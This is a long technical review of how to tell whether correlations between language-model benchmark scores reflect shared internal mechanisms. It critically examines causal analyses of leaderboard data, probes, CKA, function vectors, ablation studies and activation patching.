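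Independent component analysis assumes that the sources it recovers are independent, but people rarely fine-tune a model for one capability at a time. A typical recipe for a chat model might combine instructions, mathematics and code. If many people use such a recipe, the analysis may find the recipe instead of a capability. Near-copies of models cause a similar problem. Yang and Chen put the correlation among community merges and lightweight fine-tunes within a family at about 0.71.

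Fine-tuning is an intervention, but nobody assigned the recipes to base models at random. Jin and colleagues estimate that, at a given level of compute, fine-tuning changes scores by an average of +13.9 points on IFEval, +3.7 on MATH and −4.4 on MMLU-Pro. These are causal effects only if all base models receive similar kinds of fine-tuning, an assumption the researchers say is hard to defend. For example, the estimates are biased if people choose Qwen for mathematics because it responds well.

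Their robustness checks are the best evidence about how much these problems matter. In one, they removed every fine-tuned model whose average score was below that of its base model. The inexactness coefficient rose to 0.13, and the weight from instruction following to mathematics became negative for both Llama models (−0.36 and −0.33). For the Qwen models it was +0.32 and +0.06. Jin and colleagues say the overall pattern is the same, but an arrow that changes sign is not the same. Failed fine-tunes may have produced much of the original Llama result, because a botched run damages both skills at once. (Filtering by score is also a form of selection, however.)

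Another check included two smaller base models. The first factor changed from general problem solving to a trade-off between general reasoning and more specialised skills. The weight on the arrow from instruction following to mathematics stayed positive but fell to about 0.13 for the two original Llama models.

The method can also fit the data well but give an odd causal order. On an older version of the leaderboard, it put truthfulness upstream of general reasoning. On three mathematics subjects from MMLU, it put college mathematics upstream of elementary mathematics, though the coefficient was only 0.02.

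Related methods have done poorly in tests where the right answer is known. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, built a tunnel with a coloured light at one end and two rotating polarising filters. They set the colours and angles themselves, then gave three methods the images and sensor readings from the tunnel. None consistently recovered the settings. One method's estimates correlated with the true settings at 0.89 on simulated images but only 0.29 on real ones. On the real images, it also produced a very different causal graph on each of five runs. Gamella and colleagues did not test HCA, which would need a similar trial.

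### What the arrows predict

If the assumptions held, the arrow from instruction following to mathematics would imply that fine-tuning to directly improve only instruction following should raise MATH scores by an amount that depends on the base model. In a small experiment relevant to this prediction, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned base models on IFEval's own prompts, with answers written by GPT-4.

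We can use the weights to calculate how much the MATH score should have risen. Llama-3-8B's IFEval score rose by 38 points, which adds 0.93 × 38, or about 35, to the second factor. Multiplying that by 0.27 gives a predicted rise of 9.5 points on MATH. The full prediction is higher, because MATH is itself part of the second factor.

| Base model | Rise in IFEval | Predicted rise in MATH | Observed rise in MATH |
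|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 38 | at least 9.5 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17 | at least 9.3 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 | at least 9.5 | 3 |

Gemma-2-9B, which was not part of the causal model, gained 47 points on IFEval and lost one on MATH. Jin and colleagues interpret the experiment as support for the causal arrow, and note that the effect was larger for Qwen than for Llama, in line with the weights in their causal model. The effect for Qwen is in the right direction, but the sizes are far too small, and Llama shows no effect.

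This doesn't refute the causal claim, because training on a test's own prompts can raise the score more than it improves the ability being tested. The developers' instruction-tuned models improved more on MATH (from 29% to 55% for Qwen2.5-14B), but their training probably included mathematics.

A better experiment would randomly assign copies of one base model to training on instruction data without any mathematics or to a neutral control. It would then measure instruction following on new prompts and grade mathematics answers without regard to format. If instruction following clearly improved and mathematics did not, the claim that better instruction following causes better mathematics would be false for that base model. If mathematics scores improved only when grading also required a specific format, the effect would be on answer format.

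Training on mathematics alone would also test the fitted model, in which the third source should affect only the third factor. But MATH counts towards the second factor too, so if MATH rises by ten points, IFEval has to fall by eight or nine to keep the second factor constant. If the training raised MATH without lowering IFEval, the fitted model would be wrong. A fall in IFEval would be weaker evidence for the fitted model, since fine-tuning on one subject often damages other skills anyway.

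### A model that separates size from capability

Ryan Kearns's Oxford thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, uses the same leaderboard to study construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Kearns wanted to estimate capabilities that don't just reflect model size or the quirks of particular tests.

A study of 4,395 models and 19 subtasks of BBH, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects, found an average rank correlation of 0.64 between subtasks, and 0.48 after removing the part that parameter count predicted. Its "structured capabilities model" combines scaling laws with factor analysis. Size influences several capabilities, as in a scaling law, and those capabilities influence the scores, with a separate error term for each test, as in factor analysis. The study also transformed the scores so that the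 relationship is an S-shaped curve with a floor at the level of guessing.

An ordinary factor analysis of the same scores produced one dominant general factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained. In Kearns's model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. He concludes that the general factor was a proxy for size.

His own comparison suggests another explanation. When he kept the S-shaped transformation but left size out, the three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same split as with size included. The transformation, rather than size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor, so the number of large factors can depend on the scale used for the scores. Size may still matter, since all three factors correlated with it.

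Kearns also tested whether capabilities estimated from 18 subtasks could predict scores on the remaining one. He fitted the relationship on the weakest 80% of models and predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The mean squared error averaged 1.16, against 1.47 for principal components in the style of Ruan and colleagues and 3.56 for size alone. The advantage over principal components was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single subtask.

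### What each approach can separate

| Possible source of a correlation | HCA | Kearns's model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Held fixed | Not separated |
| Size | Held fixed within each base model | Included, as parameter count |
| Quirks of a single test | No error term | Separate error term |
| One capability affecting another | Inferred from differences between bases | Not estimated |
| A fine-tuning recipe that improves several skills | Not separated | Not separated |
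| Task exposure | Only what comes from the base model | Not separated |

The two approaches could be combined, for instance by adding error terms and S-shaped curves to HCA. The combined model would still not identify the cause of a correlation that arises because a fine-tuning recipe improves instruction following and mathematics separately. HCA could represent that correlation as an arrow between the skills, and Kearns's model could represent it as a factor behind both. A shared representation inside the language models could also produce the same scores.

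Leaderboard data can suggest which causal links are worth testing. *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) uses correlations between capabilities only as descriptions, tests predictions on model families left out of the fitting, and measures causal effects in a separate experiment with paired interventions.

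## What it means for two tasks to share a representation

Some researchers look inside models to see whether they use the same computations for two tasks, because a leaderboard can't show this. A language model processes a prompt in layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for every word fragment. These numbers are called activations, and each list is a vector, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

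Suppose a model solves word problems about apples and also fills in spreadsheets. The statement that both tasks share a representation of quantity could mean three things:

1. Readable information: an observer can work out the quantities from the model's activations during either task.
2. Similar geometry: the activations for different quantities have the same arrangement in both tasks, for example with 3 close to 4 and far from 9.
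3. Shared machinery: the same components of the model do causal work with quantities in both tasks, so damaging them would harm both.

Anyone arguing that training on word problems will improve a model's spreadsheet work through a common mechanism needs to show that the two tasks use shared machinery. Readable information and similar geometry are easier to measure, but a model can have both without shared machinery.

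### Probes

A probe is a small model, usually a linear classifier, that predicts some property from a larger model's activations. To look for quantities, a researcher would record the larger model's activations on several hundred word problems, train the probe to predict the number in each problem, and test it on new problems. If the probe also works on spreadsheets without retraining, the larger model represents quantities similarly in both tasks.

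A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, adds that a probe may detect something merely correlated with the property. A probe for parts of speech, for instance, could rely on how common each word is. A very flexible probe can also fit noise.

Models sometimes hold information that they don't use. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right answer to 74% of the questions that the model had answered wrongly, 37 times the rate expected by chance. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found an overlap of only about 12% between the features that a true/false probe relied on and those that the model's own answers were most sensitive to. Conversely, in image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*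 (2025) found activations that changed the model's answer although probes could read little from them.

### Measures of geometry

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a common way to compare two sets of activations. It needs matched inputs, such as the number 3 in a word problem and the number 3 in a spreadsheet. For each task, the researcher subtracts the average activation and computes the dot product between every two inputs' vectors. This gives one table for each task, *K* and *L*, showing which inputs the model treats alike. Then

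CKA = Σ *KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ* / √(Σ *Kᵢⱼ*² × Σ *Lᵢⱼ*²)

CKA is 1 if the two similarity tables are proportional. Suppose that in word problems, one neuron has activations of 1, 2 and 3 for the quantities one, two and three, while a second neuron stays at 0. In spreadsheets, the second neuron has those activations and the first stays at 0. The two tables are identical, so CKA is 1 even though the tasks use different neurons.

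Something similar happens in real models. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, recorded activations for the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantity, order, arithmetic and other topics. In a math version of Qwen2.5, the main directions of variation for one task usually captured less than 20% of the variance in another, yet the numbers had nearly the same arrangement in each task. When the researchers rotated and rescaled one arrangement to fit another, the mismatch averaged about 0.010 across models, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled the numbers.

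The pattern extends to less closely related subjects. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) compares words for states of water, such as "icy water" and "steam", with temperatures in Celsius. The researchers calculated the change from one water word to another and tested whether these changes related to one another in the same way as the matching temperature changes. The rank correlation was 0.62, against an average of 0.31 with shuffled labels. But the matching changes pointed in almost unrelated directions, and "boiling water" and "100 °C" shared none of their 20 most active features. Cowley and colleagues say that only evidence about the model's circuits could show that it uses the relation.

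### Function vectors

CKA is hard to apply to a coding test and a history exam, because their questions have no natural pairing. Function vectors avoid this problem by summarising each task as a single vector. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, built them as follows:

1. Give the model prompts with examples of a task, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?", and record the output of every attention head. Attention heads are components that bring information from earlier words to the current one.
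2. Give it scrambled prompts, such as "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?", in which the examples no longer show a relation.
3. Insert one head's average output from the good prompts while the model reads a scrambled one, and measure how much the probability of "dirty" rises.
4. Repeat this for each head, then add up the outputs of the heads with the largest effects. The sum is the function vector.

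Step 3 is an intervention, so it shows that the chosen heads causally affect the model's behavior. If the same heads have large effects in two tasks, the tasks may share a mechanism, and the overlap is evidence that they do. Measuring the angle between the two tasks' function vectors only compares their geometry.

The two kinds of evidence can lead to different conclusions. Opiełka and colleagues chose attention heads by their average causal effect across several question formats. Yet for a single concept such as "opposite", those heads produced nearly perpendicular vectors in open-ended and multiple-choice questions. Other heads represented each concept more similarly across formats, but few of them had large causal effects. In each of four models, the ten most consistent heads included at most one of the ten most influential.

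| Evidence | Strength it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe works in both tasks | Readable information | Whether the model uses the information |
| High CKA between the tasks | Similar geometry | Whether the same components are involved |
| Small angle between function vectors | Similar geometry | Whether the same heads produce them |
| The same heads have causal effects in both tasks | Shared machinery | What information those heads carry |

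### Similarity between different models

CKA can also compare two models on the same inputs. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different data, even on images and text, develop increasingly similar representations as they improve. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their claim that the networks are approaching "a shared statistical model of reality", but says it is unclear what kind of thing that model would be.

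Similarity between models does not show that two tasks share anything inside one model. Two models' activations could match perfectly on both arithmetic and translation even if each model used separate components for the two tasks.

Convergence would also do little to explain why two test scores correlate across models. If every model had exactly the same representation, that representation couldn't explain why some score higher than others on both tests. Models might differ in how far they have converged, but scale would then be an obvious common cause of both the convergence and the scores.

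The evidence for convergence has also weakened. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways in which larger models can look more alike by chance:

- Wider models have longer vectors. For two unrelated sets of random vectors with *d* dimensions and *n* inputs, CKA is not 0 but about *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,000 dimensions and 1,000 inputs that is 0.5. (Real activations are less evenly spread, so the inflation is usually smaller.)
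- Deeper models have more layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 32 layers each give 1,024 comparisons, and the highest of 1,024 independent chance scores would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one model's inputs many times, recalculated the reported score each time, and counted only similarity above what shuffling produced. The convergence measured by CKA and similar methods then largely disappeared. The models still tended to agree on nearest neighbours, meaning which inputs were most alike. Chance agreement on this measure is low, because two unrelated models would share only about 1% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,001 inputs.

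*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that agreement about neighbours is a much weaker criterion than the common representation the hypothesis claims. Two models can agree that "wolf" and "fox" are the closest words to "dog" and still arrange everything else differently. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also warns that some of the reported alignment may come from chance correlations.

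Studies of two tasks inside one model need the same correction, especially when they use thousands of dimensions and only a few dozen examples.

### Predicting when a model learns a task

If two tasks share a representation, we might expect a model to learn them at about the same time. Liu, Sun and colleagues tested a version of this idea, which they call the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026). They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as converting a word to uppercase or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones, such as translating a French word into English and then converting it to uppercase. They tested models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters at about 20 checkpoints each during training.

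The models learned the tasks in a similar order. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 when a task counted as learned at 80% accuracy, and fell to about 0.5 when the threshold was a set fraction of the model's own best score.

The researchers then held out one composite task at a time and predicted its learning curve. At each checkpoint, they estimated its accuracy from the model's accuracy on the other tasks, giving the most weight to tasks with similar vectors. Averaged over 26 composite tasks, R² ranged from about 0.68 to 0.84 across nine models. The geometry of a model's activations can therefore help predict which tasks it learns together.

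It is hard to judge how much information the vectors carry, because R² here is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves. A prediction with the right shape scores well even if its level is wrong. Predicting from simple tasks only more than doubled the average error, from about 11 percentage points to 24, yet lowered average R² only from 0.75 to 0.69. Most learning curves rise, so even the average curve of the other tasks might score well. The paper doesn't report that comparison, which would show how much the vectors add.

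The results also don't show that the tasks share components. In eight of the nine models, the "function vectors" were averages of ordinary activations, computed without selecting heads by their causal effect. Such averages may also reflect the wording of the prompts. Five of the composite tasks begin by translating French into English, each with 171 items that are apparently the same words. Their activations would probably be similar even if the model used different components to capitalise a word and to reverse it. In the ninth model, OLMo2-13B, the vectors did come from heads selected by causal effect. It had the highest R², but one model is too few to show that the selection mattered.

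The method could help a developer estimate progress on one task from progress on others during training, whatever the mechanism. It needs the other tasks' scores at each checkpoint, so it doesn't forecast the rest of a training run.

### Models that differ only in their starting weights

Differences in scale, data and release date can make both representations and scores differ between models. *Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) avoided these confounders by using 25 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google. The copies had the same architecture, training data and objective, and differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

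Conklin measured how much of each copy's representation encoded single words and how much encoded words in context (pairs and triples of neighbouring words). He then correlated these measurements with scores after further training on two tasks: judging whether a sentence is positive or negative (SST-2) and judging logical entailment between sentences (QNLI).

| Part of the representation | Correlation with entailment | Correlation with sentiment |
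|---|---|---|
| Single words | −0.14 | 0.25 |
| Words in context | 0.41 | −0.05 |

The models didn't differ in size or data, so neither can explain these correlations. The pattern also makes sense, since you can often tell from individual words whether a review is positive, while entailment depends more on how words combine. It supports the idea that how a model represents text affects its scores.

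The correlations are modest, though, and the evidence for them is weaker than the published p-values suggest. Those p-values, below 0.001 for the correlation of 0.41 and 0.005 for the correlation of 0.25, match a sample of 125 because the analysis included five further-trained versions of each copy. But there were only 25 original representations. With 25 independent models, a correlation of 0.41 would have a p-value of about 0.04, and 0.25 could easily be chance. Conklin also picked these two tasks from a larger set, which makes chance findings more likely. However, averaging the five versions of each copy might strengthen the correlations by reducing noise.

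Even if both correlations are real, they don't show that the two tasks share a representation, because each task's score correlated with a different part of the representation. If the amount of contextual information were the only link between the scores, they would correlate at 0.41 × −0.05, or about −0.02. The starting weights may also affect many properties of a model at once, so the measured property may not be what changed the score.

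### One fact in several question formats

A single fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, might be the strongest candidate for a shared representation, because a model could store it once and use it for every kind of question. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested this in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* with 230 facts about countries, landmarks, companies and musicians. They asked a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model about each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true/false statements, at 105 points in its training.

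They reasoned that if the model has one store of facts, a fact it can retrieve in one format should be available in any other format it has learned. They counted a fact as retrieved when the probability of the right answer, adjusted for guessing, averaged above 0.6, and a format as learned when the model could retrieve at least a quarter of the facts in it.

In 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that could test the prediction, the fact had not appeared in the second format by the expected checkpoint. The figure was 50.3% for a 32-billion-parameter model. Under stricter and looser definitions of retrieval, it ranged from 49% to 51% for the smaller model and from 34% to 45% for the larger one.

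These failures don't quite prove that the model has separate stores. It may still have been learning a format in which it could retrieve only a quarter of the facts. A single store could also hold a faint trace of a fact, enough to recognise the answer in a list but not to produce it. The results partly fit this explanation. When a model already knew a fact in a format that requires choosing or checking an answer, the fact appeared on time in other formats in only 3% to 42% of cases. When it already knew the fact in a format that requires producing the answer, the range was 40% to 90%. (Both ranges leave out true/false statements as the second format, which the model learned late.)

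Elhelo and colleagues found that which facts a model recalls most easily depends partly on the format. In the final 7-billion-parameter model, particular combinations of fact and format accounted for 23% of the variance in the log-probability of the correct answer, beyond the separate effects of fact and format. If strength of memory were the whole explanation, some formats could still be harder than others, but the same facts would be easy in every format. The result therefore counts against the simplest single store, although a memory's strength might affect probabilities differently in each format. The researchers found more direct evidence by ablating parts of other models, where largely separate components handled the same fact in different formats.

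Even if a model stored the facts it uses for multiple-choice questions separately from those it uses for open-ended ones, scores on the two kinds of knowledge test could still correlate strongly across models. A model trained on more text about geography has had more chances to learn each fact in each format.

### How correlated data creates shared features

When a model uses the same features for two tasks, its training data may be the reason. *An empirical study of task and feature correlations* (Mohamud and Brink, 2025) describes a fictional case. Alice trains a network to tell cats from dogs. Bob retrains only its last layer to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones, and the retrained network works remarkably well. Dogs appear outdoors more often than cats do, so Alice's network may have learned about the setting because that helped to identify the animal.

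In the simplest model, an image has two features, *x₁* for the animal and *x₂* for the setting, whose correlation is *α*. Alice's labels depend only on *x₁*, and her training includes a penalty on large weights. Her network gives the setting no weight when *α* is 0, and its weights on the two features become equal as *α* approaches 1.

A linear version shows why. Suppose Alice predicts *x₁* from both features, each with a variance of 1, by minimising her average squared error plus *λ* times the sum of the squared weights. The weight on the setting divided by the weight on the animal is then

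*λα* / (1 + *λ* − *α*²)

With *λ* at 0.5, this ratio is 0 when *α* is 0, 0.2 when *α* is 0.5, and 0.65 when *α* is 0.9. Using two correlated features instead of one keeps both weights small. Without the penalty, the ratio would be 0 for any *α* below 1. Bob could still benefit in that case, because the animal itself is a clue to the setting.

Mohamud and Brink then controlled the correlation between two digits shown side by side in an image. The right digit matched the left with probability *β* and was otherwise random. Alice's network learned to name the left digit, and Bob retrained its last layer to name the right one. Bob's accuracy rose steadily with *β*. Because the researchers set *β* themselves, this is causal evidence that correlations in the data make one task's features useful for another.

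Bob also did better than chance when the digits were unrelated. In one type of network, his accuracy was between 19% and 69% depending on the images, compared with 10% for guessing. Traces of the right digit remained in the activations of Alice's network, and Bob's retrained last layer, which is a linear probe, could read them. This is another case of readable information that the original task didn't need.

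The experiments used small image networks, and the evidence from ordinary photographs is less certain. Alice's cat-and-dog network could separate camels from beds without retraining, but did slightly worse than chance on coffee and coins. Mohamud and Brink suggest that dogs and camels both tend to appear outdoors, but they didn't measure this. Camels may simply look more like dogs than beds do.

If language models learn in a similar way, the training data and a shared representation can be parts of the same explanation for a correlation between two abilities. Suppose many web pages contain both mathematics and code. A model that learns to predict those pages may develop features that it uses for both, and these features then affect both scores. The structure of the data is the deeper cause, and the representation mediates its effect on the scores.

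Even abilities that share features in today's models may therefore stop being correlated when the training data changes. If a developer trained the next model on data in which mathematics and code rarely occurred together, the shared features might never form, and a proxy that worked for every earlier model could fail.

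## Testing shared machinery by intervening inside a model

Researchers can test whether a model uses the same components for two tasks by disabling some of them, or by copying activations from one run into another. But damaging a model usually makes it worse at many things, so the results mean little without controls.

### Ablation and its controls

Ablation means disabling part of a trained model to see which abilities suffer. With two tasks, A and B, it works as follows:

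1. Locate the units that seem to matter for task A, for example those whose activations differ most between questions that require the ability and similar questions that don't.
2. Disable those units by setting their activations to zero, to their average, or to the values they have on a different prompt.
3. Measure the loss on new questions from both tasks.
4. Repeat this with a control set of units, and include an unrelated task.

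Suppose that removing the located units lowers the score by 20 points on A, 15 on B and 14 on an unrelated task C, while removing an equal number of control units lowers it by 12 points on each. The located units then account for only 8 extra points on A, 3 on B and 2 on C, which is little reason to think that A and B share any special machinery. Without the controls, we might have concluded that they did.

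Control units should match the located units in type as well as number, because an attention head does more than a single neuron does. The test questions should also be new, since the located units may respond only to the wording of the examples used to find them.

Li and Subramani used all of these controls in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), with six tasks and five models. For each task, they found a "circuit", the set of parts that mattered most across 1,000 examples, and tested how removing it affected performance on 200 others. For most tasks, removing the circuit hurt performance more than removing the same number and type of parts at random.

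How specific the circuits were to their tasks depended on the size of the parts. When the parts were whole attention heads and MLP blocks (the part of each layer that processes every word fragment separately), removing a task's own circuit lowered performance on that task by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. The difference was 29.4 points when the parts were single neurons. A second way of ranking the parts gave differences of 5.4 and 26.8 points. In one Llama model, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Li and Subramani point out that earlier studies took such overlap as a sign that two tasks use the same algorithm, when the shared components may just be needed for every task.

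How units are disabled also matters. Setting them to zero can push activations outside their normal range, a problem that *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) examines. The model may then fail because of these abnormal values, even if the missing information was unimportant.

### Theory of mind and pragmatics: the correlation

Theory of mind is reasoning about what other people believe, want or feel. Pragmatics is understanding what a speaker implies, as in irony. In people, the two seem to involve some of the same brain regions. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models also use shared machinery for both, first with a correlation and then by intervening inside the models.

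Across 48 open models from seven families, average scores on 22 theory-of-mind datasets correlated at 0.68 with average scores on 16 pragmatics datasets. The models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, so differences in size alone could produce a correlation this strong.

The researchers made two further predictions. One was that the two kinds of question would be equally hard after accounting for model family, size and type (base or fine-tuned). They found no credible difference, meaning that the 95% interval for the difference included zero. But the interval was wide enough to allow a model scoring 60% on one kind to score anywhere from about 42% to 75% on the other. Equal difficulty would also be little evidence of shared machinery, since tests of two unrelated skills can be equally hard.

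The other prediction was more relevant. With size and type held fixed, theory-of-mind scores should predict pragmatics scores better than general language scores do. They did, but there are three reasons for caution:

- The researchers left model family out of this analysis because the regression wouldn't converge with it. A developer's recipe that improves both skills separately could therefore explain the result.
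- They sorted size into three bands, and the lowest covers everything up to 8 billion parameters. A model with 0.5 billion counts as the same size as one sixteen times larger.
- They measured general language with two benchmarks, one of grammar and one of logical entailment, but theory of mind with 22. The theory-of-mind average may simply be a less noisy measure of how good a model is overall.

### Theory of mind and pragmatics: the intervention

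For the second part, Tsvilodub and colleagues used 20 of the models, from four families. They adapted a brain-imaging method that compares activity during stories that require theory of mind with activity during similar stories that don't. They had GPT-5 write 100 new stories or questions for each condition, based on material from earlier brain studies.

| Set | Requires theory of mind | Control |
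|---|---|---|
| Latent beliefs | Someone has a false belief, or a desire that events don't fulfil | A printed timetable is out of date, or a glass bottle bursts in a freezer |
| Communicative intent | A speaker is ironic or deceptive | A speaker is literal or makes no sense |
| Game beliefs | What does a player in a money game believe? | How much money does the player end up with? |
| Moral intent | Someone knowingly endangers a friend | Someone has an accident |

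They located units in eight ways. Four used one set each, and a fifth used all the sets together. The other three used the first two sets, separately and combined, but required a unit to distinguish every theory-of-mind condition from every control condition. Each method selected at most 1% of a model's units. As a control, the researchers used the same number of units that distinguished the stories least. They set each group to zero in turn and tested the model on the two language benchmarks and on 19 to 24 datasets that it had originally answered better than chance.

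They also tested the selected units on held-out stories. For most of the methods, the units still responded differently to the two kinds of story in at least eight of ten splits, though the stricter rule was less reliable.

The next table gives the results averaged over all models and methods. The estimates are in log-odds, where a loss of 0.25 lowers an accuracy of 70% to about 65%.

| Prediction about removing the located units | Estimate | 95% interval | Held? |
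|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers theory-of-mind scores | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 | Yes |
| Lowers them more than the control removal does | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 | Yes |
| Lowers pragmatics scores | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 | Yes |
| Lowers them more than the control removal does | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 | Yes |
| Doesn't credibly lower general language scores | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 | Yes |
| Lowers pragmatics more than general language | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 | No |

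Five of the six predictions held, but the effects specific to the located units are small. Removing the control units lowered theory-of-mind scores by about 0.19 and pragmatics scores by about 0.23, so roughly three quarters of each loss did not depend on which units were removed. The remaining 0.06 amounts to just over one percentage point for a model that scores 70%.

Even that depends heavily on one set of stories. Only three of the eight methods beat the control on both tasks. Two were based on latent beliefs, and one of those beat it only marginally. The third was based on game beliefs and had by far the largest advantage, about 0.5 on each task. The other seven methods had an average advantage of only about 0.01. The units located with game beliefs were also the only ones whose removal credibly harmed general language, so some of the effect of removing them may be broad damage.

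The communicative-intent stories are about irony and deception, so they are the closest of the four sets to pragmatics. Tsvilodub and colleagues call it puzzling that, under the stricter rule, removing the units located with these stories hurt pragmatics performance credibly less than removing the control units did.

The failed prediction matters because it was meant to show that the located units contribute more to pragmatics than to language in general. The estimate is in the predicted direction, but its interval is wide because there were only two language benchmarks. The data show neither that the losses on pragmatics and general language differ nor that they are equal.

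Other evidence suggests that the shared part is not specific to social reasoning. The researchers gave 13 of the models an entity-tracking test that involves no reasoning about minds. The model reads what several boxes contain, then says what is in one of them. For most methods of locating units, removing those units hurt performance on this test more than on theory of mind or pragmatics. A story about someone who doesn't know that their keys have moved also requires keeping track of where things are.

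So theory of mind and pragmatics may share machinery for tracking who or what is where, without sharing a model of other minds. That machinery could also help models follow the variables in a computer program. It probably isn't needed for everything, because performance on analogy tests generally fell less. A useful follow-up would be to locate units with the box test, remove them, and see whether models can still answer belief questions that require very little tracking.

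*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with a similar method, was less successful. It tested 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. Removing the units most active for a task did not lower scores significantly more than removing random ones. On a mathematics benchmark, removing the least active units lowered scores the most. Removing units located with arithmetic problems lowered theory-of-mind scores more than removing units located with theory-of-mind stories.

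Jamaa and colleagues located their theory-of-mind units with only ten stories of each kind, so the selection was probably noisy. But they drew 15 random control sets per model, which shows how much the damage varies by chance. Tsvilodub and colleagues used one control set for each way of locating units. Their effect was about one point, so many random sets would make a better comparison, especially if those sets matched the located units in typical activation size.

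### Benchmark Profiling

*Benchmark Profiling* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2025) used ablation to work out which abilities ten common benchmarks require. It defined ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning and recalling details from a passage, and used an OpenAI model to write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. Human experts matched a sample of the questions to the right ability 92% of the time.

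For each ability, they multiplied every weight in the model by the gradient of the error on those questions, which estimates how much the error would change without that weight. They set the top 1.024% of the MLP weights to zero and retested the model. The impact of an ability on a benchmark is

(original accuracy − accuracy after ablation) / (original accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

Removing the weights for quantitative reasoning lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the arithmetic test GSM8K from 77.3% to 74.2%. Guessing scores zero on GSM8K, so the impact is 3.1/77.3, or 0.04. Removing the weights for recalling details from a passage had a slightly larger impact, 0.05.

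Kim and colleagues conclude that most benchmarks draw on several abilities and that their labels can mislead. LogiQA, a logic benchmark, depended more on reasoning about time and everyday causes than on deduction. The two coding benchmarks had the largest impacts overall, which the researchers take as a sign that coding requires many abilities.

The same numbers could also come from general damage to the model. Removing the quantitative weights lowered accuracy on NQ-Open, a test of factual questions, from 17.9% to 13.6%, an impact of 0.24 and six times the impact on arithmetic. Factual questions are unlikely to depend more on quantitative reasoning than arithmetic does. NQ-Open may instead be fragile, because the model has to produce an exact answer and in many cases could only just do so. Coding is fragile too, because a single mistake can make a program fail.

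The experiment lacks a control that zeroes an equal number of randomly chosen weights of similar size. If this control produced much the same profile, the profile would reflect how easily each benchmark breaks. All the diagnostic questions have four options, so the method may also have selected weights that handle the multiple-choice format.

The researchers repeated the analysis with a Qwen and a Mistral model and reported an average similarity of 0.64 between profiles, where 1 means identical. But by their formula, two sets of ten random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 would score about 0.85 or more, so 0.64 is weak evidence that the three models depend on the same abilities.

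### Patching and subspace transfer

Activation patching replaces one activation with another instead of disabling it. It uses two prompts that differ in one respect. In the first story, Anna leaves her keys in a bowl and Ben moves them to a drawer while she is out. In the second, Anna watches him do it. Asked where Anna will look for her keys, a good model answers "bowl" for the first story and "drawer" for the second. The researcher runs the model on the first story, saves the activation of one component, and inserts it when running the model on the second. If the model now answers "bowl", that component carries information that can change the answer.

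*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that what a patch tests depends on the direction of copying. Copying a component's activations from a prompt that produces the behaviour into one that doesn't tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether the component is necessary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation, new prompts and control patches of unrelated activations.

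Subspace transfer adapts patching to two tasks by copying only a few directions of an activation:

1. For task A, learn a small set of directions in which swapping the values of two activations also swaps the model's answers.
2. Do the same for task B, and check both sets on new questions.
3. Use A's directions to make swaps in task B, and count how often the answer changes as intended.
4. Compare this with B's own directions and with random ones.

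The result is a recovery rate:

recovery = (success with A's directions − success with random ones) / (success with B's own − success with random ones)

If B's own directions work 80% of the time, random ones 5% and A's 42.5%, the recovery is 50%.

*Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) applied this to arithmetic. A model can reach 52 by adding 17 and 35 or by subtracting 39 from 91, and it can read the problem as text or in an image, which gives four conditions. In each condition, the researchers found 22 directions, out of 3,840 in Gemma4-12B-it, that controlled the answer.

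Using directions from text in images, or the reverse, recovered 45.5% of the effect on average over all eight pairings. It recovered 53.2% for the four pairings in which the operation stayed the same. For those four, the researchers also tried translating between the two sets of directions, and tested the translation on held-out sums:

| Method (text and images, same operation) | Recovery |
|---|---|
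| Reuse the directions unchanged | 53.2% |
| Rescale only | 0.6% |
| Rotate | 71.8% |
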